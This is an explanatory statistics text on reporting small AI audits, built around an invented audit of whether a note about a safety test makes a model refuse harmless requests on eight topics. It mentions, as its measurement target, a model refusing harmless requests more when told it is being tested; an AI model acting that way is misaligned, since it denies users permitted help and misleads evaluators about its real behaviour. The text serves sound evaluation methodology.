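$$\binom{40}{10}\Big/\binom{49}{10} \approx 0.103$$

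Four or more exceptions in branch A would be at least as unlikely. Adding those outcomes gives a two-sided p-value of 0.17.

This p-value overstates how unusual A is, because the auditor picked A after seeing its split. If the effect were equally strong on all eight topics, the ten exceptions would fall at random among the 49 discordant pairs. In 18% of such random assignments, branch A or branch C receives no exceptions and passes Bonferroni, which leaves at least one significant branch even though the topics don't differ.

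The auditor can also test all eight branches for differences at once. Let $s_j$ be the number of changes in the suspected direction in branch $j$, $d_j$ its number of discordant pairs, and $\pi = 39/49$ the overall direction share. The usual measure of variation between branches is

$$X^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{(s_j - d_j\pi)^2}{d_j\,\pi(1-\pi)}$$

For the invented audit it is 5.8, compared with an average of 7.1 under random dealing. The direction shares range from 0.50 to 1.00, but samples this small would usually vary slightly more even if all topics had the same true share.

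None of this proves that the topics are alike. Testing whether two topics differ takes much more data than testing whether one topic shows an effect. If the true direction share on topic A is 0.95, a single test at the 0.05 level has 93% power to detect the effect with nine discordant pairs. To have 80% power to show that topic A differs from a topic with a share of 0.75, the auditor would need more than 50 discordant pairs on each topic. With a dozen prompt pairs per branch, the auditor could not support the claim that A has the largest effect unless the other topics show no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

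### What pooling assumes

The pooled split of 39–10 is strong evidence that the note changes refusals on at least one topic. That conclusion requires the pairs to be independent, but not the topics to be alike. The pooled direction share of 0.80 is a good estimate for an individual topic only if the topics are similar. It also counts every discordant pair equally, so branch C, with ten pairs, has more influence than branch H, with three. Averaging the eight direction shares with equal weight gives 0.77.

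Pooling works badly when effects run in opposite directions. If one branch splits 9–0 and another 0–9, the pooled split is 9–9 and the p-value is 1. Fisher's exact test comparing the branches gives 0.00004, because the note clearly acts differently on the two topics. In Abeliuk and colleagues' audit of Chilean names, two models favoured opposite status groups in tone, so averaging them would partly cancel the effects.

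An auditor who reports a pooled result should also check the variation between branches. With few pairs, this check can miss moderate differences, but complete reversals are easy to see.

### A large audit that tested for differences

Auditors of intersectional bias face the same choice of comparison on a much larger scale. They test whether a language model treats people with two identities, such as Muslim women, differently than each identity alone would predict. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM GerryMandering* that a common way of testing this produces many false findings.

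Many audits report an intersectional effect when a combination of identities is further from the average person than either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show why this criterion is flawed, using a model that rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, a Muslim woman is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ points from the average person. That is further than three or four, so an audit using this criterion would report an intersectional effect, although the combination has no effect of its own.

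Their alternative uses the sum of the separate effects as the baseline. Let $\bar{y}$ be the average answer profile of all people, $u_a$ and $u_b$ the shifts that go with identities $a$ and $b$, and $\bar{y}_{ab}$ the average profile of people who have both. The interaction is the departure from the sum:

$$\Delta_{ab} = \bar{y}_{ab} - (\bar{y} + u_a + u_b)$$

The method, called Addis, tests these departures in four steps:

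1. Fit a regression that predicts each person's answers by adding up the effects of all their identities.
2. For each combination, average the gaps between actual and predicted answers. The size of this average gap is the combination's score.
3. Create 2,000 comparison datasets by keeping every prediction and randomly flipping the sign of each person's gap. Refit the regression and recompute the scores each time.
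4. Put the scores on a common scale, because small groups vary more, and record the highest score in each comparison dataset. Flag a combination if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima.

Flipping the signs removes only the interactions and leaves the separate effect of each identity in the predictions. Existing audits often shuffle the identity labels among people and compare their results with the shuffled data. Shuffling also removes the separate effects, so it tests whether identity matters at all. The random dealing of exceptions in the invented audit works like the sign flips, because it keeps the shift that all topics share and removes only the differences between them.

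Rahul and colleagues tested both approaches on 150 synthetic datasets without interactions, each with 738 combinations. They then added interactions to the data and counted how many each method found.

| Score | What the comparison data keep | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further away than either identity alone | Nothing | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 0.06 |
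| Further away than either identity alone | Separate effects | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| Distance from the sum (Addis) | Separate effects | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 0.99 |

Better comparison data remove nearly all the false flags, even with the old score. The old score still misses two thirds of the planted interactions because it measures only distance from the average person. An interaction that moves a combination at a right angle to the sum of the separate effects barely changes that distance. For moderate interactions of this kind, the old score found none and Addis found 53%.

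The comparison of 84% with 32% somewhat favors Addis, because the planted interactions copied combinations that Addis had flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. False flags appeared in 8.7% of datasets, above the intended 5%, but larger checks with 500 datasets per setting gave rates between 2.6% and 7.0%.

Those error rates apply to continuous scores. The models in the study answered on four- or five-point scales, and rounding can create an interaction where none existed. Suppose the underlying score is 2.2, scores above 2.5 round to 3, and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On rounded data, Addis raised a false flag in 20.0% of datasets, not counting flags on combinations where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. The preregistered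 rule counts every flag as false, which gives 40.0%. Three existing methods that test for departures from addition did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets even under the more lenient count.

The test itself seems to work on rounded data. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive, Addis flagged 4.7% of 2,600 datasets. The extra flags therefore reflect real departures from additivity on the answer scale, but these are weak evidence about how the model treats people. Refusal labels are an even coarser form of rounding. The same shift towards refusal can change many labels on a topic where the model is undecided and few on a topic where it almost always answers.

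For the real audit, the researchers created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six identity attributes, such as gender, religion and caste. They asked 14 models to answer 82 questionnaire items about each person's personality and mental health. Across the 13 open models, Addis flagged an average of 22 of the 738 combinations. The usual criterion, with shuffled labels and the same correction, flagged an average of 52, and only about nine combinations appeared in both sets. Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. In a fresh sample, about half of all flagged combinations were significant again, and rewording the prompts often changed the direction of an interaction.

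Each tested combination had at least 50 people, several times more than the number of prompt pairs per branch in a small audit. Many combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50, so for these the study used sets of four prompts that describe the same person with neither label changed, only caste changed, only class changed, and both changed. With these prompts, the study found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 open models, which the main audit could not detect. An auditor with few prompts can use the same design to test one suspected interaction directly.

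### Partial pooling

Estimating each topic separately gives 1.00 for topic A, from nine discordant pairs, and 0.50 for topic G, from four. Complete pooling gives every topic the same estimate, 0.80. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that pulls each topic's estimate towards the common average, most strongly for the topics with the least data.

A *beta-binomial model* makes this simple to calculate. The auditor starts with a *prior*, an assumption about the direction shares before looking at the branch. Here, the prior is worth ten discordant pairs and centred on 0.80, so each branch gets ten imaginary pairs, eight of which change in the suspected direction:

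$$\text{estimate}_j = \frac{s_j + 8}{d_j + 10}$$

For branch A this gives 17/19, or 0.89, and for branch G 10/14, or 0.71.

| Branch | Split | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9–0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| B | 7–1 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| C | 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D | 5–1 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| E | 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F | 3–1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| G | 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| H | 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

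Topic A still has the highest estimate, but its lead over the others has shrunk. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that its true direction share lies between 0.73 and 0.99, a range that includes the estimates for most other topics. Pulling A towards the average also counteracts the exaggeration that comes from selecting the most extreme branch.

A full *hierarchical model*, also called a multilevel model, estimates the centre and strength of the prior from all branches together, so the auditor doesn't have to fix them. It starts from vaguer assumptions about the average effect and how much effects vary.

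### The case for pooling instead of correcting

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that a hierarchical model usually makes a separate correction unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals around the estimates but leaves the estimates unchanged. A hierarchical model moves the estimates closer together, especially when the groups look similar in the data, so fewer differences stand out.

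They show the effect on a comparison between two groups. Let $\sigma_y$ be the standard error of each group's own estimate and $\sigma_\theta$ the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. Partial pooling multiplies the z-score of the difference, which is the difference divided by its standard error, by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_y^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}$$

If the standard error is twice the true spread, this factor is 0.45. An uncorrected z-score would then have to reach 4.4, instead of the usual 1.96, for the pooled difference to count as significant. If the true differences between groups are large, the factor is close to 1 and the model hardly changes the comparison.

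Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on an experiment that measured how much coaching raised university entrance test scores in eight schools. The schools' standard errors ranged from 9 to 18 points. Each simulated experiment compared all 28 pairs of schools.

| True spread between schools | Method | Comparisons significant | Of these, correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
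| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With a spread of 5 points, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulated experiments, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The simulation suits the hierarchical model because it draws the true effects from the normal distribution that the model assumes.

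Gelman and colleagues also doubt that the effect of a social programme is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about falsely rejecting that hypothesis than about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. In their main example, a programme for premature babies at eight sites, separate tests found a significant effect at seven sites, Benjamini-Hochberg at six and Bonferroni at five. If the programme helped at every site to some degree, the corrections removed only true findings.

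They make an exception for effects close to zero. They write that a classical correction may be reasonable for the survey on attractive parents and the sex of their children, because the null hypothesis is approximately true there. Many behavioural audits resemble this case. A note about a safety test probably changes a model's internal probabilities a little on every topic, but on many topics the change may be too small to alter any refusals.

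### Objections to relying on the model

The result depends on the prior, especially in small branches. The next table shows how the estimates for A and G change under other priors.

| Prior | Branch A | Branch G |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 2 pairs, centred on 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Worth 10 pairs, centred on 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Worth 40 pairs, centred on 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Worth 10 pairs, centred on 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

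The centre of 0.80 also comes from the audit, including branch A's own nine pairs. Centring the prior on the other seven branches, at 0.75, would lower A's estimate to 0.87. An auditor can use several priors and report how much the estimate changes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with a beta-binomial model, letting the prior's parameters vary within chosen ranges.

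A hierarchical model can estimate the strength of the prior from the data, but eight small branches contain little information about it. In the invented audit, the best fit is no variation between topics, which would put every estimate at 0.80. The best fit to the real data from the eight schools is also no variation. The audit's data are only about twice as likely under no variation as under the prior worth ten pairs, so the auditor can't tell these two apart. The data are about 35 times less likely under the prior worth two pairs than under no variation, which is evidence against that prior.

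*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, used 40 simulated groups of eight words to compare a hierarchical model of all eight with the same model applied to one word alone. Pooling the words made the intervals for two of the model's main quantities 2.1 and 1.7 times narrower. According to the paper, the simulation doesn't rule out that the intervals contain the true value too rarely. An auditor with eight branches should likewise not assume that a narrow interval is accurate.

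Pooling also assumes that the branches are *exchangeable*, meaning that the auditor has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. This may hold when the branches are topics of the same kind. An audit that crosses languages with user groups has more structure, because branches in the same language probably resemble each other. Gelman and colleagues say that the model should include such structure and that building it in can be difficult.

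A hierarchical model also doesn't guarantee an error rate for any particular branch. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), which uses health data, follows Gelman and colleagues and accepts a subgroup only if the pooled model gives a high enough probability that it benefits. Suppose an auditor uses a similar rule and reports an effect on any topic whose direction share exceeds one half with at least 95% probability. With the prior worth ten pairs, branch G passes at 95%, even though its discordant pairs split evenly. The probability from the prior alone is 98%, so G's own data slightly lowered it.

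If the note affects the other topics but not topic G, this rule will often pass G anyway. With four discordant pairs, G passes whenever at least two change in the suspected direction, which happens by chance 69% of the time. An auditor can reasonably say that topic G probably resembles the others, but presenting this as a finding from the tests on topic G would be misleading.

Rahul and colleagues included MAIHDA in their comparison, a hierarchical model that social epidemiologists use to study combinations of identities. On rounded data without planted interactions, it raised at least one false alarm in 29 of 30 datasets. Rounded answers are a hard test for every method, and MAIHDA isn't designed to limit the family-wise error rate, but the result shows that estimating all groups in one model doesn't automatically prevent false alarms. Arawjo chose a framework based on error rates for the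 evalstats library, but acknowledged that one of the library's recommended intervals supports the Bayesian approach.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical models of AI evaluations. The paper recommends the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points and states that it needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything at once.

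Their first example has far more data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimates a success rate for each domain on the *logit* scale, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and assumes that the domain values come from a common normal distribution. The estimated success rates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. The overall estimate is midway between the two, whereas a simple average over all answers would be closer to the reasoning rate because that domain has more questions.

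The prior in this example would be a poor default for a small audit because it gives less than 5% probability to a standard deviation between domains above 0.2 on the logit scale. With thousands of answers, the data can overcome the prior. In the invented audit, fixing the standard deviation at 0.1 and the centre at 0.80 would give both branch A and branch G an estimate of 0.80, so the model would remove almost any difference between topics. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which is very important with only a dozen pairs per branch.

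Their rule for comparing results treats two results as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. But a branch with little data can have an interval wide enough to contain another branch's. With a flat prior, which treats all direction shares as equally likely, the interval for branch H runs from 0.19 to 0.93 and the one for branch C from 0.39 to 0.89, so they would count as equivalent under this rule on the basis of 13 discordant pairs. To show that two effects are equivalent, the auditor should instead estimate the difference between them and check that its whole interval lies within a range of differences too small to matter.

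Other recent studies use hierarchical models for narrower purposes. *DEPART* (2026) analyses the accuracy of language models across languages and benchmarks, mainly to estimate how much of the variation comes from the language and how much from its interaction with a particular model or benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only a single result, so the data are better suited to this purpose than to identifying one unusual combination.

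*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compares people who had help from a language model with people who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partially pooled them, then chose a pooled model because it predicted left-out data better. An auditor could fit both kinds of model to the branches, but with only eight branches the comparison may not clearly favour either.

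*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three other methods, including resampling whole clusters. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical estimates of how reasoning effort affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from cluster resampling. Stability is useful in a small audit, but stable estimates can still be wrong. A strong prior would make the estimates for topics A and G very stable even if the note had opposite effects on them.

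## How to report branch results when power is low

If an auditor reports only that branch A was significant and the other seven weren't, readers can't tell which of the seven came close, which had no chance of reaching significance, or how uncertain the effect in branch A is. A table with one row per branch provides most of this information, and the auditor can fill it in without new data.

### A table with every branch

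| Branch | Pairs | Discordant pairs | Split | Direction share (95% interval) | p-value | Holm-adjusted p-value | Minimum attainable p-value | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 9–0 | 1.00 (0.66 to 1.00) | 0.0039 | 0.031 | 0.0039 | 0.98 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 7–1 | 0.88 (0.47 to 1.00) | 0.070 | 0.49 | 0.0078 | none |
| C | 12 | 10 | 7–3 | 0.70 (0.35 to 0.93) | 0.344 | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.98 |
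| D | 12 | 6 | 5–1 | 0.83 (0.36 to 1.00) | 0.219 | 1 | 0.031 | none |
| E | 12 | 5 | 4–1 | 0.80 (0.28 to 0.99) | 0.375 | 1 | 0.0625 | none |
| F | 12 | 4 | 3–1 | 0.75 (0.19 to 0.99) | 0.625 | 1 | 0.125 | none |
| G | 12 | 4 | 2–2 | 0.50 (0.07 to 0.93) | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | none |
| H | 12 | 3 | 2–1 | 0.67 (0.09 to 0.99) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | none |

The last column gives the smallest true direction share detectable with 80% power at the Bonferroni level of 0.00625, given the branch's number of discordant pairs. Branch A passes only if all nine of its discordant pairs go in the same direction, so its smallest detectable share is the number whose ninth power is 0.80, or about 0.98. "None" means the branch can't pass.

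The table needs a row for every branch the auditor tested, because readers can't check a correction without knowing how many tests it covers. If the report left out branches E to H, a reader would correct for four tests and get an adjusted p-value of 0.016 for branch A instead of 0.031. The evalci library by Chandrahas guards against this by correcting across every pairwise comparison, including those the user doesn't plan to report.

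The number of pairs shows how much data a branch had, but the test can use only the discordant pairs. Evalci prints each result in one line with the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of items. That suits a benchmark with thousands of questions, but for a small branch the line should also show how the discordant pairs split, so that readers can redo every other calculation with a test they prefer.

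Readers who want to combine the audit with others can use the unadjusted p-value to correct for a larger family. The adjusted p-value belongs next to any claim about a single branch. Branches C and H both have an adjusted p-value of 1, but the minimum attainable p-value shows that C had enough discordant pairs to pass, while H could not have passed with any split. The last column shows that C was still unlikely to pass, because its test would reliably have detected only an effect that pushed nearly every changed answer the same way.

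An auditor can also calculate the smallest detectable effect before running the audit. A branch of 12 pairs passes Bonferroni only if at least nine pairs are discordant and all of them change in the same direction. Even if the note never turned a refusal into an answer, it would have to raise the refusal rate by about 80 percentage points to give the branch an 80% chance of passing. Without a correction, the required increase would be about 58 points. An auditor who considers such effects implausible knows in advance that the design can't test single topics.

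### Intervals for one branch

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated audits. The exact interval in the table contains every direction share that an exact test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For branch A, the lower limit is the share at which nine agreeing pairs have a probability of 2.5%:

$$\pi^9 = 0.025, \qquad \pi = 0.025^{1/9} \approx 0.66$$

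Branch A's interval, from 0.66 to 1.00, excludes one half, consistent with its p-value of 0.0039. But it also includes shares such as 0.7, far below the observed 1.00. Branch B's interval starts at 0.47, so it includes one half, as it must with a p-value of 0.070.

Readers usually care more about the change in the refusal rate than about the direction share. For paired yes/no data, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary change in each direction before calculating a standard error. Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $s$ the number that the model refused only with the note and $t$ the number it refused only without it. With $u = (s+1)/(n+2)$ and $v = (t+1)/(n+2)$, the interval is

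$$(u - v) \pm z\sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u-v)^2}{n+2}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Branch A has $u = 10/14$ and $v = 1/14$, which gives a rise of 32 to 96 percentage points. The centre is 64 points, below the observed 75, because the imaginary changes pull the estimate towards zero.

For branch B, the same formula gives a rise of 5 to 81 points. This interval excludes zero, although the exact test isn't significant. The formula is an approximation and agrees better with the mid-p test, which gave B a p-value of 0.039. Arawjo's software uses the formula and the mid-p test together. Arawjo validated the interval only for 15 or more items, and the branches have 12. An auditor with branches this small should use the exact test and the exact interval to decide what counts as a finding, and the Bonett-Price interval only to describe how large the change may be.

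Many charts show one standard error on each side of the estimate instead of a 95% interval. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, although viewers tend to assume it almost always does. For branch A, the bar would run from 62 to 88 points. The usual way to get a 95% interval is to double the standard error, but this works poorly with fewer than 30 observations. Arawjo therefore asks developers to plot 95% intervals and label them, which many published charts don't do.

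### Intervals for all eight branches at once

With eight separate 95% intervals, the risk that at least one misses its true value is up to 34%. *Simultaneous intervals* are wider, so that all eight contain their true values with 95% probability. The *Šidák* method, which Arawjo recommends, gives each of $m$ intervals the confidence level $0.95^{1/m}$. For eight intervals this is 99.36%, which raises $z$ from 1.96 to 2.73. The calculation assumes that the branches are independent. Bonferroni intervals don't require this assumption, and their level is almost the same, at 99.375%.

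| Branch | Observed change in refusals, percentage points | 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +75 | 32 to 96 | 20 to 100 |
| B | +50 | 5 to 81 | −10 to 96 |
| C | +33 | −18 to 75 | −36 to 93 |
| D | +33 | −8 to 65 | −22 to 80 |
| E | +25 | −14 to 57 | −28 to 71 |
| F | +17 | −19 to 48 | −32 to 61 |
| G | 0 | −34 to 34 | −48 to 48 |
| H | +8 | −24 to 38 | −36 to 50 |

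The exact interval for A's direction share widens in the same way, from 0.66–1.00 to 0.53–1.00. Its lower limit is now just above one half, consistent with the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.031. An auditor who writes about branch A because it stood out should report this wider interval, since a separate 95% interval doesn't account for choosing A from eight branches.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. None of branch A's 12 pairs changed against the suspected direction, so no resample can include such a change, and the simplest bootstrap interval is too narrow. It runs from 50 to 100 points, while the Bonett-Price interval starts at 32. If no answer in a branch changed, the bootstrap interval would run from zero to zero.

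In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a student compares eight prompts for a small model that sorts support messages into categories. The student tests all 28 pairs of prompts on 20 hand-labelled messages. Arawjo repeatedly drew sets of 20 from 120 messages and treated the results on all 120 as the truth. The simplest 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time, and a more elaborate version only 82%. With a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals still missed its true difference in about 90% of draws. With the same correction, at least one Bonett-Price interval missed in only 0.6% of draws, which makes these intervals more conservative than the permitted 5% requires.

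The corrected Bonett-Price intervals are cautious, which reduces their power. With 20 messages, they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% with 80 messages. Evalci attaches bootstrap intervals to all its paired tests, so an auditor who uses it on small branches should replace those intervals.

### "No effect found" and "no effect"

To claim that an effect is absent, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*, which makes absence the claim that requires evidence:

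1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, for example 10 percentage points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a rise larger than the margin, at the 0.05 level.
3. Test whether they rule out a fall larger than the margin, at the same level.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

The two one-sided tests amount to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5% on one side.

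Branches E to H fall far short of this standard. Their 90% Bonett-Price intervals would fit inside the margin only if the auditor treated changes of up to 51 points as negligible for branch E, 42 for F, 29 for G and 33 for H. Branch G had equal numbers of changes in each direction, but its results are still compatible with a rise of more than 25 points.

Twelve pairs are too few even in the most favourable case. If no answer in a branch changed at all, the true rate of refusals caused by the note could still be as high as

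$$1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

with 95% confidence, so the auditor couldn't rule out a rise of 22 points. A margin of 10 points would require 29 pairs without a single change. If one pair in four changed for reasons unrelated to the note, the auditor would need about 210 pairs in the branch for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Few small audits can support a claim of absence for any single topic.

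### Two studies that label inconclusive results

In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) reports an estimate without a test conclusion if the comparison has less than 80% power to detect the smallest effect of interest. Choi tests whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" make people disagree more about what a sentence implies. The study sorts 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, into four classes by the kind of word they contain. Differences between classes are on a scale from −1 to 1, and Choi sets 0.33 as the smallest effect of interest and treats anything below 0.147 as negligible.

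The smallest class had only 28 items and showed the largest estimated difference from the baseline class, 0.43. Because of the power rule, Choi draws no test conclusion from this difference, but notes that it would have counted as a discovery under BH without the rule.

In the invented audit, the rule would withhold a conclusion from every branch. If the smallest direction share of interest is 0.8, branch A has 13% power and branch C has 11%. The rule seems too strict for branch A, because its exact p-value is valid with any number of pairs. Low power makes a significant result less trustworthy and exaggerates the estimated effect, but the auditor can report the p-value with that warning. The rule works well for non-significant branches, because it stops the auditor from claiming evidence of no effect when the test had little chance of detecting one.

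Choi interprets null results by where their intervals fall. Three comparisons, each with at least 99% power, tested whether the kind of disagreement differs between classes. Two intervals lie entirely within the negligible range. The third runs from −0.19 to 0.04, so it rules out a difference of 0.33 but allows one slightly larger than negligible. An auditor with enough data could similarly label branch results "negligible", "smaller than the effect of interest" or "inconclusive".

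The study also measures how much its main result depends on labelling errors. Software sorted the sentences, and a manual check suggested that up to 16% of the labels in one group might be wrong. Choi then changed labels in the way that would weaken the result most. The result stayed significant until 22% of that group's labels had changed, but the effect became negligible at 14%. Because 14% is below the possible error rate, Choi weakened the claim, following a rule fixed in advance.

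For a small branch, it takes a minute to check whether a finding would survive one labelling mistake. Suppose one of A's nine discordant pairs is mislabelled and the model treated both prompts alike. The split becomes 8–0, the p-value 0.0078 and the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value 0.063. One wrong label out of 24 would remove the audit's only finding, and the report should mention this.

The second study shows how to count inconclusive results, which a summary can easily obscure. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a program that uses grammatical rules to shorten prompts, making them cheaper for models to process. They compared it with the strongest of seven existing methods in 56 combinations of dataset, degree of shortening and measure, using 200 test questions per dataset and a BH correction within each dataset. Nine comparisons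 were significant losses for the new program, none was a significant win, and 47 were inconclusive. They write that these counts "do not establish performance equivalence".

"Inconclusive" is the right description of these results. In one of the inconclusive comparisons, models answered 39.5% of questions correctly with the new program and 47.1% with the best of the seven methods. A gap of almost eight points may be chance in a sample this size, but it is too large to call negligible. The abstract, however, describes the program's performance as "similar" to that of recent methods. Readers who see only the abstract may take 47 inconclusive tests as evidence of equality, although Ma and colleagues reject that reading in the main text, the limitations and the appendix.

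### Wording the results

The same care has to reach the sentences that people will quote. The table gives two versions for three of the branches.

| Branch | Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The safety note makes the model refuse harmless requests on topic A, but not on other topics." | "On topic A, nine of 12 answers changed, all towards refusal with the note (p = 0.031, adjusted for eight topics). The size of the effect is very uncertain and probably overestimated. New prompt pairs should test it." |
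| B | "The note has no significant effect on topic B, so the model handles this topic consistently." | "On topic B, seven of eight changed answers went towards refusal with the note (adjusted p = 0.49). With eight changed answers, no split could have been significant after correction, so the result is inconclusive." |
| H | "The model behaves the same on topic H with and without the note." | "Only three of 12 answers on topic H changed, too few for a significant result in either direction. The refusal rate may have fallen by 24 points or risen by 38." |

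The second claim in the overstated sentence for branch A is worse than the first, because the other seven branches together also lean towards refusal. The sentence for B could also be wrong in the opposite direction if it called 7–1 "a trend towards significance", which would present a result that failed the test as a weaker kind of success.

If the pooled test was the planned primary test, the summary should report it first, because the 39–10 split across all topics is much stronger evidence than the result for any single topic. If the abstract mentions only branch A, readers see only the least reliable number in the audit.

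### Planning a confirmation set

A *confirmation set* consists of new prompt pairs that the auditor writes after singling out a branch and uses to test that branch alone. The test needs no correction for the other seven topics, because the new answers played no part in choosing topic A. The number of pairs depends on the true direction share:

| True direction share | Discordant pairs for 80% power | Prompt pairs if three in four are discordant | Prompt pairs if half are discordant |
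|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.7 | about 50 | about 67 | about 100 |

Selection probably inflated both A's observed share (1.00) and its discordance rate (three quarters, compared with half in the whole audit). For planning, the pooled share of 0.80 is a safer assumption, and 0.7 is safer still if the budget allows it. The auditor should also be ready to write 40 pairs rather than 27.

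A fixed set of 27 pairs also gives less power than the table suggests, even if A's rate is right, because the number of discordant pairs will vary. The average power is about 75%. It is better to keep adding pairs until 20 are discordant, without looking at the direction of the changes.

With 20 discordant pairs, a split of 15–5 or better in the original direction confirms the effect. If topic A has no effect, chance produces such a split only 2% of the time. If one branch in eight has a real effect with a direction share of 0.8, a survivor like A has a 17% probability of being false before confirmation and about 0.5% after a successful one. The new estimate is also free of the exaggeration caused by selecting A, but it is still imprecise. The exact interval for a 15–5 split is 0.51 to 0.91.

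A failed confirmation is harder to interpret, because a test on 20 discordant pairs misses the effect 58% of the time if the true share is 0.7. The report should give the new interval and avoid calling the original finding refuted. The test should exclude the nine original pairs, because pooling them with the new ones would bring back the selection bias.

Before running the new pairs, the auditor should write down:

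- the hypothesis, including the direction
- the test, its level and the number of discordant pairs at which to stop
- the model version, the sampling settings and the exact text of the note
- the rule for labelling refusals, and who applies it without seeing which prompt had the note
- the grounds for discarding a faulty pair
- what the report will conclude from each possible result

Choi's study shows why the last item needs checking. One of its written rules would have treated a null result as support for an explanation that the result counts against. Choi noticed this only after seeing the data, corrected the rule and disclosed the change. Working through the possible outcomes beforehand would have revealed the mistake.

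Readers also need to be able to verify when a plan was written. Choi kept the plans in a log with a version history, but controlled that history and lost part of it when someone accidentally deleted the project folder. Sending the plan to an outside party or a public registry avoids both problems.

### More pairs or fewer branches

An auditor limited to 96 prompt pairs can concentrate them on fewer than eight topics. Suppose that exactly one of the eight topics has a real effect, that the auditor doesn't know which one, and that half of all pairs are discordant. The next table gives the chance of finding the effect. In the second and third rows, the auditor picks the topics at random and may leave out the affected one. All designs limit the risk of a false alarm to 5%.

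| Use of 96 prompt pairs | Chance of success, share 0.8 | Chance of success, share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight topics, 12 pairs each | 1% | 3% |
| Four topics, 24 pairs each | 12% | 29% |
| Two topics, 48 pairs each | 18% | 24% |
| Eight topics, six pairs each, then 48 new pairs on one topic | 32% | 51% |

Testing all eight topics with 12 pairs each is by far the worst choice. Dropping six topics at random is better, because the remaining two then get 48 pairs each, which gives each topic 74% power to detect an effect when the share is 0.8. An auditor who knows which topics matter most does better still by keeping those.

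The last design splits the budget between screening and confirmation. The auditor runs six pairs per topic, picks the topic where changes towards refusal most outnumber changes away from it, and tests that topic once at the 0.05 level on 48 new pairs. With a share of 0.8, the auditor picks the right topic only 39% of the time, but when they do, the confirmation test has 82% power. The design can confirm only one topic, so an auditor who expects effects on several would have to divide the second half of the budget.

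Dropping topics also leaves the audit with nothing to report about them, and a regulator may need some data on every topic. A report should list the topics that the auditor considered and left out. The screening design gives an estimate for each topic, though most will be too imprecise to support a conclusion.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports much of this reporting format in principle but gives little help with small branches. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a three-part draft guide, AI 800-2, which includes a part on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes the guide's practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Arawjo, evaluators should give confidence intervals and reduce the errors of judge models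 under guidelines proposed by NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He adds that such guidance often doesn't specify which methods to use, and that existing recommendations mostly assume large benchmarks.

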